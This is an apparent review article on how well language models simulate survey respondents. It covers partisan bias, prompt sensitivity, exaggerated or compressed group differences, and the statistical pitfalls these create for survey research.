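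A newer model can be as accurate as an older one for the whole public but less accurate for each party. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash both had a median error of 6.7 points for the whole public. The newer model's error was 20 points for Democrats, up from 12, and 33 points for Republicans, up from 25.

Models that rely heavily on party should be least accurate for people whose other traits are unusual for their party. Shor and colleagues conclude that models perform much worse for such groups and give Black Republicans as an example, but their figures for this group, which cover only GPT-3.5 Turbo, are mixed. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than for Republicans in general. But the draft's "majority" score, which appears to be the share of issues on which the model and the real group had the same majority position, was 0.5 for Black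 Republicans and 0.8 for all Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so chance could have changed their measured majority position on closely divided issues. The figures show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was unreliable for Black Republicans, but not that it was much worse for them than for other Republicans.

### Predicting vaccine attitudes from six traits

Newer models have much the same difficulty with Republicans on at least one question that is not narrowly about party politics. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the sex, age, education, family income, religion and party of each of 340 respondents from the 2022 General Social Survey. The models predicted how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the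 federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale. Each model answered ten times per person, and its most common answer counted as the prediction.

Huang and Lee compared the models with an ordered logit, a regression for answers that have a natural order. They fitted it using the same six traits and tested it only on people left out of the fitting. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the real answers. The regression scored 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on federal oversight. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.43, and were clearly worse than the regression in four of the six comparisons. The task is hard partly because the six traits are weak predictors of people's views on vaccines, but the regression's results show that most of the models did not use even that information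 well.

The models also made different mistakes on vaccine safety. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real answers, in steps on the five-point scale, for members of each party.

| | Chose "neither agree nor disagree" | Shift in the average answer | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 26% | | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.67 towards agreement | 0.61 | 0.86 |
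| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 0.56 towards disagreement | 0.60 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 0.05 towards disagreement | 0.58 | 1.23 |

GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree that vaccines are safe. Claude predicted that 34 percent would disagree, more than eight times the actual 4 percent.

Claude's errors rose steeply from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, even after Huang and Lee controlled for the other five traits. The two parties' real answers on vaccine safety differ by only 0.64 steps on average. The pattern is consistent with Claude treating Republicans as vaccine sceptics, but the regression of errors on traits cannot show how it arrived at its answers. The models' errors differed less between the parties on federal oversight, where the parties' real answers are further apart relative to the length of the scale.

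On vaccine safety, all the models chose the neutral answer far less often than people did. Huang and Lee point out that people often choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they have no opinion, and suggest that the models infer an opinion from every profile. On federal oversight, however, the models put between 56 and 86 percent of people in the middle category, so they did not avoid the middle of every scale.

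### Changing the order and layout of the traits

The order in which a model is given a person's traits can change its estimates of a group's opinions. Order would hardly matter if the model used each trait as information about the person. Shor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate the same 200 respondents 100 times, shuffling the traits each time. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates of support were more than 10 points apart. The largest range was 20 points, on whether to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

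These ranges compare the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across the runs was only about 2 points on most issues and 4 at most, so a researcher who picked one order at random would usually have been within a few points of the average. Some of that variation may come from randomness in the model's replies, since the draft reports no repeated runs in the same order. The test also covers only one old model.

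Huang and Lee found that the order of details in a profile still matters in some newer models. Moving party from the end of the profile to the beginning raised weighted kappa on federal oversight by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude, and reduced the average size of their errors. It made no clear difference for Gemini. Writing the profile as a list of labelled fields instead of sentences also helped GPT-5.4-mini and Claude. Both changes may work by making party more prominent, but Huang and Lee proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

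Changing "you" to "the respondent" within one version of the prompt had no detectable effect on kappa for any model. When the change affected the size of the errors or the overall distribution, the third-person wording did worse.

A prompt that improves agreement can make the simulated population less realistic. Huang and Lee compared a casual prompt, which addressed the model as "you" and described the person in sentences, with a formal one that listed the traits as a survey record. Averaged over three positions for party in the prompt, the formal version raised Claude's kappa, a measure of agreement, by 0.046 on federal oversight. It also moved the distribution of Claude's answers about a tenth further from the real distribution, though it moved the other two models' distributions closer.

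The formula for weighted kappa shows how agreement can rise without better predictions:

kappa = 1 − MSE / D

MSE is the average squared error, and D is the MSE expected if the predictions had the same average and spread but no relation to the real answers. When the averages are equal, D is the variance of the real answers plus the variance of the predictions. If these variances are 0.6 and 0.2 and the MSE is 0.56, kappa is 1 − 0.56/0.8, or 0.30. If the variance of the predictions then rises to 0.4, with the same correlation to the real answers, the MSE rises to 0.66 and D to 1.0. Kappa rises to 0.34 even though the errors are larger. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where Huang and Lee found a higher kappa, including the average for Claude, the squared error was also higher.

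The way a prompt states income can change a model's answers. When Huang and Lee replaced the exact income in the casual prompt with an income bracket, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution on vaccine safety moved further from the real one and Claude's moved closer, with no clear change in kappa for either. The sample was small and covered two questions, so the best prompt here may not be the best elsewhere. Researchers therefore need some real answers to check both the individual predictions and the distribution from the model they are using.

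### Identity inside the model and in its answers

A model might simulate a group badly because it lacks information about the group, or because it has the information but doesn't use it when answering. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Mistral-7B, a small base model, using Pew survey data on how 169 groups had answered. Each group was defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

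Robbani measured how far apart each pair of groups was in their real answers, and how far apart they were in the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. If the model's internal arrangement of groups resembles the real one, groups with similar opinions should be close together in both. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances, using the most informative of the model's components, reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, but only about 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. These figures correct for picking the best of more than a thousand components.

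The answers hardly reflected this arrangement. When the whole identity in the prompt was replaced with another group's, the predicted distribution moved closer to that group's real answers by only 0.004 on average, while the total error was about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, while the model's answers for them differed by 1.7.

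Robbani also trained a simple formula to predict a group's answers from the model's internal numbers. The formula's predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers, so the model contained information that its answers did not reflect. But this information was mostly about the questions, not the groups. Predicting the average of other groups' real answers was even more accurate.

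Robbani's finding that identity barely affects the answers conflicts less than it seems to with Shor and colleagues' finding that models rely heavily on party, because the two studies measured different things. Shor and colleagues' regressions show which traits account for the differences between simulated people, while Robbani's swap shows how large the differences are compared with the model's error. Suppose a model puts support for a policy at 52 percent among Democrats and 48 percent among Republicans, whatever their other traits. Party then accounts for every difference between the groups, but changing someone's party moves the answer by only 4 points. Robbani's average is also a net figure, so a large change that overshoots the second group's real answers adds little to it.

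This cannot explain everything, because most of the models that Shor and colleagues tested put simulated partisans further apart than real ones, which requires large changes in the answers. The studies also used different models and questions. Shor and colleagues asked many models, most of them trained as assistants, about 30 disputed policies. Robbani tested Mistral-7B on Pew questions covering a much wider range of subjects, and read only the probabilities of the answer letters, which can differ from what a model writes.

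Training as an assistant does not seem enough to explain the difference. Swapping identities moved the answers of the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B by 3.9 percent of their error, compared with 3.2 percent for the base model on the same questions. The type of trait mattered more. In the base model, the figure was 9.2 percent for groups defined by race and ideology but 1.0 percent for groups defined by education and income. This only partly fits the finding that political traits have the most influence, because the three kinds of group that included party scored between 1.6 and 3.6 percent. Party can therefore dominate the answers of many models but not all, and a researcher can check a particular model by changing only the party in its prompts.

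## Evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups

A model that relies mainly on party may simulate Democrats and Republicans who are further apart than real ones. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found this exaggeration when ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo was asked to answer as real American survey respondents. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 show that newer models also exaggerate, especially on political questions. The size of the exaggeration depends on the model, the prompt and how researchers calculate the gap.

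### Copies of 7,530 real people

Bisbee and colleagues had the model simulate 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. They gave it each person's age, sex, race, marital status, education, income, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. They then asked it to rate 16 groups, including the two parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims and Christians, from that person's point of view. The ratings used a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (warm). The researchers collected 30 sets of ratings per person, about 3.6 million ratings in all.

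The survey had asked real people about 11 of the 16 groups. Since every simulated person was based on a real respondent, a perfect simulation would have produced the same distribution of ratings. Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test because the subject was American politics, the survey is famous, and the model's training data extended past both survey years.

Across all respondents, the simulated averages were close to the real ones and put the 11 groups in nearly the same order. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a lenient standard. The standard deviation was roughly 20 points for the political groups, so an average could be almost 20 points off and still meet it.

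The errors were larger when the researchers divided respondents by party and race. Many subgroup averages were off by 10 to 20 points, mostly towards more hostility. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more than real Democrats do and liked conservatives less. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme, particularly Black Republicans. The overall averages had understated these errors because one party's excess warmth towards a group partly cancelled the other's excess coldness.

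### Differences that the human data do not support

Political scientists usually want to know how opinions vary with people's traits, so Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real and the simulated ratings. Each coefficient estimates how much ratings differ with one trait among people who are alike in the others. The simulated coefficient differed significantly from the real one in 48 percent of cases, and in 32 percent of those cases, or about 15 percent of the total, it also had the opposite sign.

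With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so these percentages do not measure the size of the errors. The errors varied by trait. Ideology had much the same effect on simulated ratings as on real ones, while party had too strong an effect. The simulation reproduced the effects of the other traits much less accurately.

Voter registration is a clear example. In 2020, real registered and unregistered people with otherwise similar traits differed in their feelings towards only one of the 11 groups, and that difference was marginally significant. Among simulated people, registration made a significant difference for nine groups. A researcher relying on the simulation would have reported a divide that the survey hardly supports.

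The simulation gets age wrong in a subtler way. Older people were colder towards the Democratic Party than younger people in both the survey and the simulation, but they also differed in income, marital status and ideology. Among real people who were alike in these and the other traits, age made no clear difference in 2016, and in 2020 older people were, if anything, warmer towards the party. Among simulated people who were alike in the same traits, older people were still colder. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues conclude in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that the model had picked up the simple association between age and party feeling but not how it changes when other traits are held constant.

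According to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), later work has generally cited the study as an example of how successful language models can be. The close overall averages justify that reading only for someone who needs nothing more than overall averages from a survey.

### The cost of artificial precision

The simulated ratings also varied too little. Averaged over the groups rated, their standard deviation was about 40 percent of that of the human ratings. Together, these errors can mislead a researcher who uses a simulation to plan a survey, because exaggeration makes a difference look larger and low variation makes it look easier to detect.

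Bisbee and colleagues illustrated this with affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own party and how warmly they rate the other. The average gap was 47.4 points in 2012. The number of people a researcher would need to survey to test whether it has grown since then depends on the size of the change and on how much partisans differ from one another.

| | Human data, 2016 and 2020 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
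|---|---|---|
| Change since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 points | 16.1 points |
| Respondents needed for 80% power | 129 | 16 |
| Respondents needed for 90% power | 172 | 21 |
| Respondents needed for 99% power | 299 | 35 |

Power is the chance that a study will detect a change of the stated size. For 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of respondents is approximately:

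n = (2.8 × standard deviation / change)²

This gives 127 for the human data and 13 for ChatGPT. The figures in the table are slightly higher, as expected from a calculation that allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples.

By the same formula, the exaggerated change alone would cut the required sample by a factor of about 2.6. The low variation among simulated partisans alone would cut it by a factor of about 3.8, so it contributes more to the underestimate. If the researcher trusted the simulation and surveyed 16 real partisans, the study would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting the actual change, instead of the planned 80 percent.

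Making the model more random did not help. Bisbee and colleagues had already set its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, to 1, and higher settings produced gibberish or answers in the wrong format. Asking the model how confident it was did not help either. When the stated confidence was higher, the model's 30 ratings for the same person tended, if anything, to vary more.

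### Was the partisan gap 6.5 times too large, or 9 percent?

The power calculation also shows that the model modestly exaggerated the gap in partisans' feelings about the parties. Adding each change to the 2012 figure gives a gap of 55.2 points among real partisans and 59.9 among simulated ones, which is about 9% larger. The model exaggerated more on some other ratings, such as Democrats' feelings about liberals and conservatives.

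In their first analysis, from April 2023, Bisbee and colleagues used a simpler prompt that left out ideology, marital status, voter registration and political interest, and they found a much larger exaggeration. They report in the supplement that the gap between feelings towards Democrats and Republicans was about 6.5 times as large in that simulation as in the survey.

The average gap among partisans cannot have grown that much, or even doubled, because real partisans already rate the parties about 55 points apart on a 100-point scale. The large number comes from averaging ratios. The supplement describes dividing each respondent's simulated gap by their real gap and then averaging the results, which gives enormous weight to people who rate the two parties almost equally.

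Suppose one person rates the parties 5 points apart and another rates them 80 points apart, while the model simulates both with a gap of 60 points. The ratios of simulated to real gaps are 12 and 0.75, which average about 6.4. But the average gap rises only from 42.5 to 60 points, a ratio of 1.4. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios are sensitive to small real gaps, and they also report the raw differences.

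The direction of the April result is more reliable than its size. The researchers divided respondents by race and party and, within each group, compared the real and simulated gaps in feelings between the two parties, between liberals and conservatives, between Black and white Americans, and between Christians and Muslims. The real gap was larger than the simulated one in only five comparisons, and significantly larger in two. They found similar exaggeration when they replaced the election study with a 2021 survey of 2,322 people.

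Later runs weakened the finding. Bisbee and colleagues report that exaggeration appeared in all their new samples except those from a first-person prompt, but was inconsistent across traits and rated groups. They therefore moved the finding out of the main article, which focuses on low variation, unreliable regressions and results that are hard to reproduce.

### Other prompts and other models

The exaggeration depended on the traits in the prompt. When Bisbee and colleagues gave the model only a person's political traits, its errors were almost the same as with the full description. When they gave it only the non-political traits, its errors rose sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. With the full description, when two real people's ratings differed by 10 points, their simulated copies' ratings differed by about 6 points on average.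 Without political traits, the copies' ratings differed by less than 1 point.

A ratio of 6 to 10 is consistent with exaggeration between parties because it compares individuals. Two Democrats with identical traits may feel quite differently about their party for reasons no survey recorded, and a model can't reproduce those differences from the traits alone. It can therefore exaggerate the gap between two parties while missing much of the variation among individuals.

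The researchers also changed "You are" to "I am" in the simple prompt, because people tend to overestimate how extreme their political opponents are and the model might do the same when it describes someone else. The first-person prompt produced less polarised ratings, and simulated partisans were no longer too hostile towards the other side's ideological group. But the average error in individuals' simulated ratings rose for every rated group except liberals and Muslims.

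Bisbee and colleagues concluded that their main criticisms applied just as strongly to GPT-4. To limit costs, they collected one answer per person and asked only about Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives. GPT-4's average error was about the same as its predecessor's, and its answers still depended too much on party. Its ratings of liberals and conservatives varied less than people's do, while its ratings of the parties varied more.

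Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, made the opposite error. Its simulated partisans were colder towards their own party and warmer towards the other than real partisans are, except in how Black Republicans felt about the Democratic Party. Falcon put the partisan gap at about 30 points, 17.5 below its 2012 level, when the real gap had risen to about 55. Its ratings also varied too little, so a researcher who based a power calculation on them would have planned a study of just 13 respondents to confirm a fall in polarisation that had not happened.

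Falcon may have compressed the gap partly because it was bad at the task. It often replied with blanks, web code or another question, so the researchers asked ten times and averaged the valid numbers. For a conservative Republican's feelings about the Democratic Party, the valid answers were 26, 4, 35 and 40. If some of a model's numbers have little to do with the person in the prompt, averaging them pulls every group towards the same middling score. Falcon's result is good evidence that not all models exaggerate, but weaker evidence that Falcon represented partisans as more moderate.

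### The same prompt three months later

Bisbee and colleagues ran their simple prompt unchanged in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on 25 June, between the last two runs. The researchers fitted a straight line to each pair of runs, predicting the later rating from the April rating.

| Rating in April | Expected in June | Expected in July |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 19 |
| 20 | 23 | 34 |
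| 50 | 51 | 57 |
| 80 | 79 | 79 |
| 100 | 98 | 94 |

The small changes in June are about as large as the model's randomness would produce. In July, the coldest ratings became much warmer and the warmest became slightly cooler. Two groups that the model had rated 20 and 80 in April would be 45 points apart in July instead of 60, so an update to the product would have removed a quarter of the gap. OpenAI did not explain the change. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that further feedback training may have stopped the model from expressing very cold feelings, or that new training text may have changed its answers.

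The ratings were even less stable within parties. Among Democrats, independents or Republicans alone, the April ratings had almost no correlation with the July ratings. Nearly all of the agreement between the two runs came from the model giving different ratings to different parties, so a study of disagreement among Republicans would have had almost no reproducible data.

An open model avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it again, but it was less convenient at the time. Rating only the two parties with Falcon took 59 hours of rented computing and cost $265.50, more than Bisbee and colleagues had paid for their main ChatGPT data on 16 groups.

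### Richer profiles and newer models

Those experiments are more than three years old, and their prompts contained about ten facts per person. Pew Research Center tested a newer model with digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from extensive information about individual real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

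In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), Pew also found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to answer some questions almost unanimously. Pew runs polls, so it has an interest in the continued use of human respondents, but its findings agree with those of academic researchers who do not run polls for a living. The large errors Pew found for Republicans also match what Shor and colleagues found on policy questions and Huang and Lee found on vaccine safety.

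A model can exaggerate the gap between two groups by giving nearly everyone in each group the same answer. On Pew's 2017 question about guns, 76 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans said that easy legal access contributes at least a fair amount to gun violence. If a model gave each party's majority view to 95 percent of that party's members, the figures would be 95 and 5 percent, and the gap would grow from 37 points to 90. If both parties had leaned the same way, the same error would have erased the gap. Exaggeration is therefore most likely on questions where the groups' majorities disagree, and people interested in polarisation tend to study these questions.

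Giving a model more information about a person can even make its simulation of them more extreme. Nudo (2025) based simulated users on 1,186 real people who discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to political posts as these users, and the researchers compared the replies with what the real users had written. The models received a brief indication of each user's politics and, in one of the two versions, some of the user's recent posts as well.

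When given little information about users, the models often failed to imitate them faithfully. Giving the models the users' recent posts made the simulated users' language more coherent and their politics more consistent with those of the real users, but also made the simulated users more ideologically extreme and more toxic. Nudo calls this pattern "generative exaggeration", meaning that a model amplifies a person's most noticeable traits beyond what the person's own behaviour shows.

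More information about a person can make a model's estimate both more accurate and too extreme. Suppose a user's real position is 4 on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is the centre. A model with little information might estimate 0, and one with the user's posts might estimate 7. The second estimate is closer to the truth and on the correct side, but too extreme. Similarly, in Bisbee and colleagues' experiment, including political traits reduced the errors for individuals even though the simulated partisans were too far apart.

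The X study differs from a survey in ways that probably favour exaggeration. People who argue about elections on X are more politically engaged than most, and their posts may over-represent their strongest opinions. A model that imitates those posts could make these people seem more extreme than they would in a survey. The comparison with the users' real replies rules out the possibility that the simulated users were extreme only because real users of X are.

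### Exaggeration beyond party politics

Chen and colleagues tested whether two Claude and two Llama models also exaggerate on other questions that companies and social scientists might ask. The gap ratio of about 16 on their question about government responsibility was extreme. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, gives a more typical range of 2 to 4 for attitudes linked to identity.

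In one of the article's examples, confidence in banks, the share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across political categories. In the simulation, politics was "about 67% determinative", which probably means that it explained 67 percent of the variation in answers. Among real people, politics explains at most about 2 percent of the variation in whether they chose "a great deal".

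According to Pipeline Mag, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group most likely to give a particular answer in 50 percent of the comparisons on the General Social Survey and 72 percent on the World Values Survey. Random guessing would be wrong 67 percent of the time with three groups and 75 percent with four. In 28 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons, the simulation also showed a divide that did not exist among real people. Using a larger model did not solve either problem.

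Some of the errors in choosing the top group may come from noise in the human data, because the study used only about 100 respondents per question. If these respondents fell into four equal groups of 25, a share of 20 percent would have a standard error of 8 points. When the real groups differ by a few points, noise that large can change which one ranks first. Sampling noise explains the exaggeration less well, because it usually makes the real groups look further apart than they are, which lowers the gap ratio.

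When the gap ratio is above 2, a simulation can be less accurate than the survey average. A company that used such a simulation to decide which customers to target could do better by assuming that all its customers are the same.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) found this result on a much wider range of subjects. The study compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys of Americans and Canadians on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. It examined groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers.

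Exaggeration only partly explains why models did worse than the survey average. Ratto found that models exaggerated group differences on some topics, compressed them on others, and rarely got right which groups differed most. Compression alone could not make a model worse than the survey average if its overall average was correct and its groups differed in the right direction. The models must therefore have exaggerated many differences beyond the limit, reversed them, or misjudged the public as a whole.

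Models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job. On some questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race while leaving out real differences in access to services and other parts of people's lives. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may make another less accurate.

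## Evidence that models flatten groups or make them look alike

Models can also remove differences among real people. They may make members of a simulated group agree with one another too much (flattening) or make two simulated groups differ too little (compression). The two errors can occur separately. ChatGPT 3.5 flattened partisan groups but slightly exaggerated the gap between them, while Falcon-40B flattened the groups and compressed the gap.

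### Too little disagreement within a group

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson studied flattening in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covered 3,200 participants, 16 identities and models that included GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined its members would. A model misportrays a group if its answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. Such answers can still convince most readers, who are outsiders too. According to the literature review in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), the main findings were that the models misrepresented minorities and understated the variation within groups. Huang and Lee report that Generation Z was among the identities models misportrayed most often.

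*CoMPosT* (Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang, 2023) proposes a measure of caricature in written answers. A simulation counts as a caricature if a classifier can tell the persona's text from the model's ordinary text on the same topic, and the persona's text is closer to what is typical of the persona than to what is typical of the topic. For example, a simulated pensioner who talks mostly about being old when asked about a film would meet both conditions. The measure applies to free text, so it can detect stereotyped answers on subjects no survey has covered, but it can't show how far a simulated group's opinions are from those of the real group.

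Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured how often people who share several traits give the same answers. They used 640 synthetic South Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered the original survey questionnaire as these personas, two personas with the same combination of traits chose an identical pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents with the same combination. The personas' answers matched this often even though each prompt included a different life story.

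On a question about balancing work and family, practically all the personas across the country chose the same position, which only 61 percent of real respondents preferred. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* also found too much agreement among simulated residents of Baltimore, even though the model had each real resident's answers to an earlier survey.

### Answers that fit together too well

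A single simulated respondent can also be too consistent. On Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's 68-item questionnaire about work, the standard deviation of each respondent's answers averaged 0.79 in the simulations and 1.19 among the real employees. This is different from the spread ratio, which measures differences between people. A population could contain many different people who each use only a narrow part of the scale.

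The simulated answers also tended to be too strongly related to one another. This makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is, because psychologists judge reliability partly by how well the items agree. Their usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, can be calculated from the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose real people's answers to an 18-item scale correlate at 0.2 on average between items, which gives an alpha of 0.82. If simulated answers correlate at 0.5 on average, alpha rises to 0.95. A researcher who tested a new questionnaire on the simulation would think the questionnaire was more precise than it is.

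Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that these faults affected other analyses too. When they fitted a formula to simulated respondents and used it to predict real employees' answers, its average R², the share of variation it explained, was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the same average for everyone. A formula fitted to real people scored 0.28. They also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude appears to influence another through a third. Four were statistically significant in the simulations but absent from the human data. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real answers solved the problem.

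The differences between groups were much more accurate. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched a persona between ordinary employee and manager, the answers moved by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44. The human data gave little reason to expect gender to matter, and changing it moved the answers by 0.06. These comparisons are rough, because real managers also differ from other employees in age and experience, while the experiment changed only one fact. They still show that models can get the gap between two groups about right while making individual respondents unrealistic.

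### Groups that look more alike than they are

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports the largest set of compressed differences. It used a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and the American part of a 2023 international survey on national identity. For each respondent, a model received 15 facts, which included age, income, race and religion but not party, along with the person's answers to eight other questions. The model then gave a probability for each possible answer to a new question.

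Wang and colleagues checked only group differences that were clear in the human data, meaning that two groups were at least 5 percentage points apart and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. This left 1,281 differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the other. A simulation counted as reproducing a difference if the simulated difference met the same conditions in the same direction. The researchers also fitted a regression to other respondents' answers, using the same information the models received.

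The median of the 11 open-weight models reproduced 41.8 percent of the Pew differences, up from 22.6 percent when it had the eight answers but no profile. Its median gap ratio was 0.21 in both surveys, which would shrink a real difference of 20 points to about 4. For three in ten differences, a researcher using the simulation would have concluded that the groups were less than 5 points apart. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, but other researchers use that word for too little disagreement within a group.

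In the Pew survey, for example, the share who did not want the federal government to prioritise reducing inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among white respondents. The regression put the gap at 17 points, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though each prompt gave the person's race.

The median hides large differences between models.

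| Model | Pew differences reproduced | Median gap ratio, Pew | Median gap ratio, national identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 30% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 59% | 0.64 | |
| Regression | 82% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Wang and colleagues tested five model families at two sizes, and in every family the larger model reproduced more of the Pew differences, by 6 to 18 points. Severe compression therefore occurs mainly in small or older models. Gemma 4 31B had a higher median gap ratio than the regression but reproduced far fewer differences, because the median can be good even when individual gaps are too large, too small or reversed. The regression's ratio is below 1 partly because its fitting method penalises large effects.

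### Circumstances, attitudes and religion

Models reproduced differences in people's circumstances much better than differences in their attitudes. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the Pew questions to sort them into circumstances, such as debts and savings, and attitudes, such as views on government and inequality. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in circumstances and 22 percent of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92 and 77 percent, respectively, so the respondents' information helped predict their attitudes, but the models used it poorly. The gap remained for differences of 20 points or more, of which the median model reproduced 92 percent for circumstances and 34 percent for attitudes.

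The contrast between circumstances and attitudes is clearest for religion. In the Pew survey, the median model's gap ratio for differences between religious groups was 0.63 for circumstances and zero for attitudes. In the national identity survey, its ratio for differences by ethnic origin was 0.01. The regression's ratios in these cases were between 0.45 and 0.67. The models preserved differences between income groups much better, with an overall ratio of 0.71.

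Simulations reversed some differences between groups. Real Catholics were 34 points more likely than real atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models made atheists more likely to say so. In the national identity survey, real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models made them less likely to. Of the differences that a simulation clearly showed in one direction or the other, about one in nine was reversed. The rate was about a quarter for religion in the Pew survey and almost half for ethnic origin in the national identity survey.

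To find out where the simulated differences came from, Wang and colleagues paired each person's eight answers with the profile of a randomly chosen respondent. The median model's predictions reproduced 36 percent of the Pew differences and 25 percent of those on national identity when grouped by the profiles in the prompts, but 12 percent in each survey when grouped by the respondents' actual traits. The regression's predictions reproduced 27 and 15 percent when grouped by actual traits, so the regression drew more on what people had said about other subjects.

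For example, real people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the experiment with mismatched profiles, the median model produced a 51-point gap between the two groups when they were defined by the income in the prompt, but only a 2-point gap when they were defined by real income. A company that checks whether simulated customers show familiar income differences could therefore approve a model that responds mostly to the income label and hardly to the customers' own answers.

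### When the direction is no better than chance

The gap ratio measures the size of a difference, but a researcher also needs to know which group is more supportive. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-6-sol's Korean personas with real respondents on eight two-choice questions about environmental policy and the country's low birth rate. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the model got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10.

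Small differences in the human surveys might have arisen by chance, so some of these reversals are weak evidence of error. But the model did no better when the test was limited to human differences above 5 points. It matched 14 of these 39 differences and reversed 19. In the human surveys, 53 percent of people over 60 put penalties and law enforcement ahead of voluntary efforts to protect the environment, compared with 49 percent of those aged 19 to 29. Among the personas, the over-60s were the least likely of all the age groups to do so, at 32 percent.

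All six models that Jang and colleagues tested had this problem. Each got the direction right in only 29 to 51 of the 110 comparisons, and was off from the real shares by an average of 23 to 31 points. The tests were harsh in one respect, because the main runs always took the model's most likely answer. On questions where nearly every persona agrees, a few exceptions can decide which group appears more supportive. But when the researchers let GPT-6-sol choose less likely answers too, it still got only 44 directions right.

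Adding demographic traits to the prompt reduced the average gap between the model's answer shares and the survey's from 41 points, without any persona, to 30. Adding a life story barely changed the average gap, which was 31 points, but it could change individual results greatly. On a question about climate technology, 76 percent of the personas with only demographic traits chose the first position, compared with 12 percent of those with life stories and 51 percent of real people. More detailed personas may therefore answer differently from simple ones without matching the population any better.

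On some questions, the three models that Ratto tested removed real differences in access to services and other lived experience. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models kept most differences in circumstances. But many of their questions were about savings and debts, which follow closely from income, and the prompt gave the person's income. Access to a service may also depend on where someone lives or how staff treat them, which is harder to infer from a profile.

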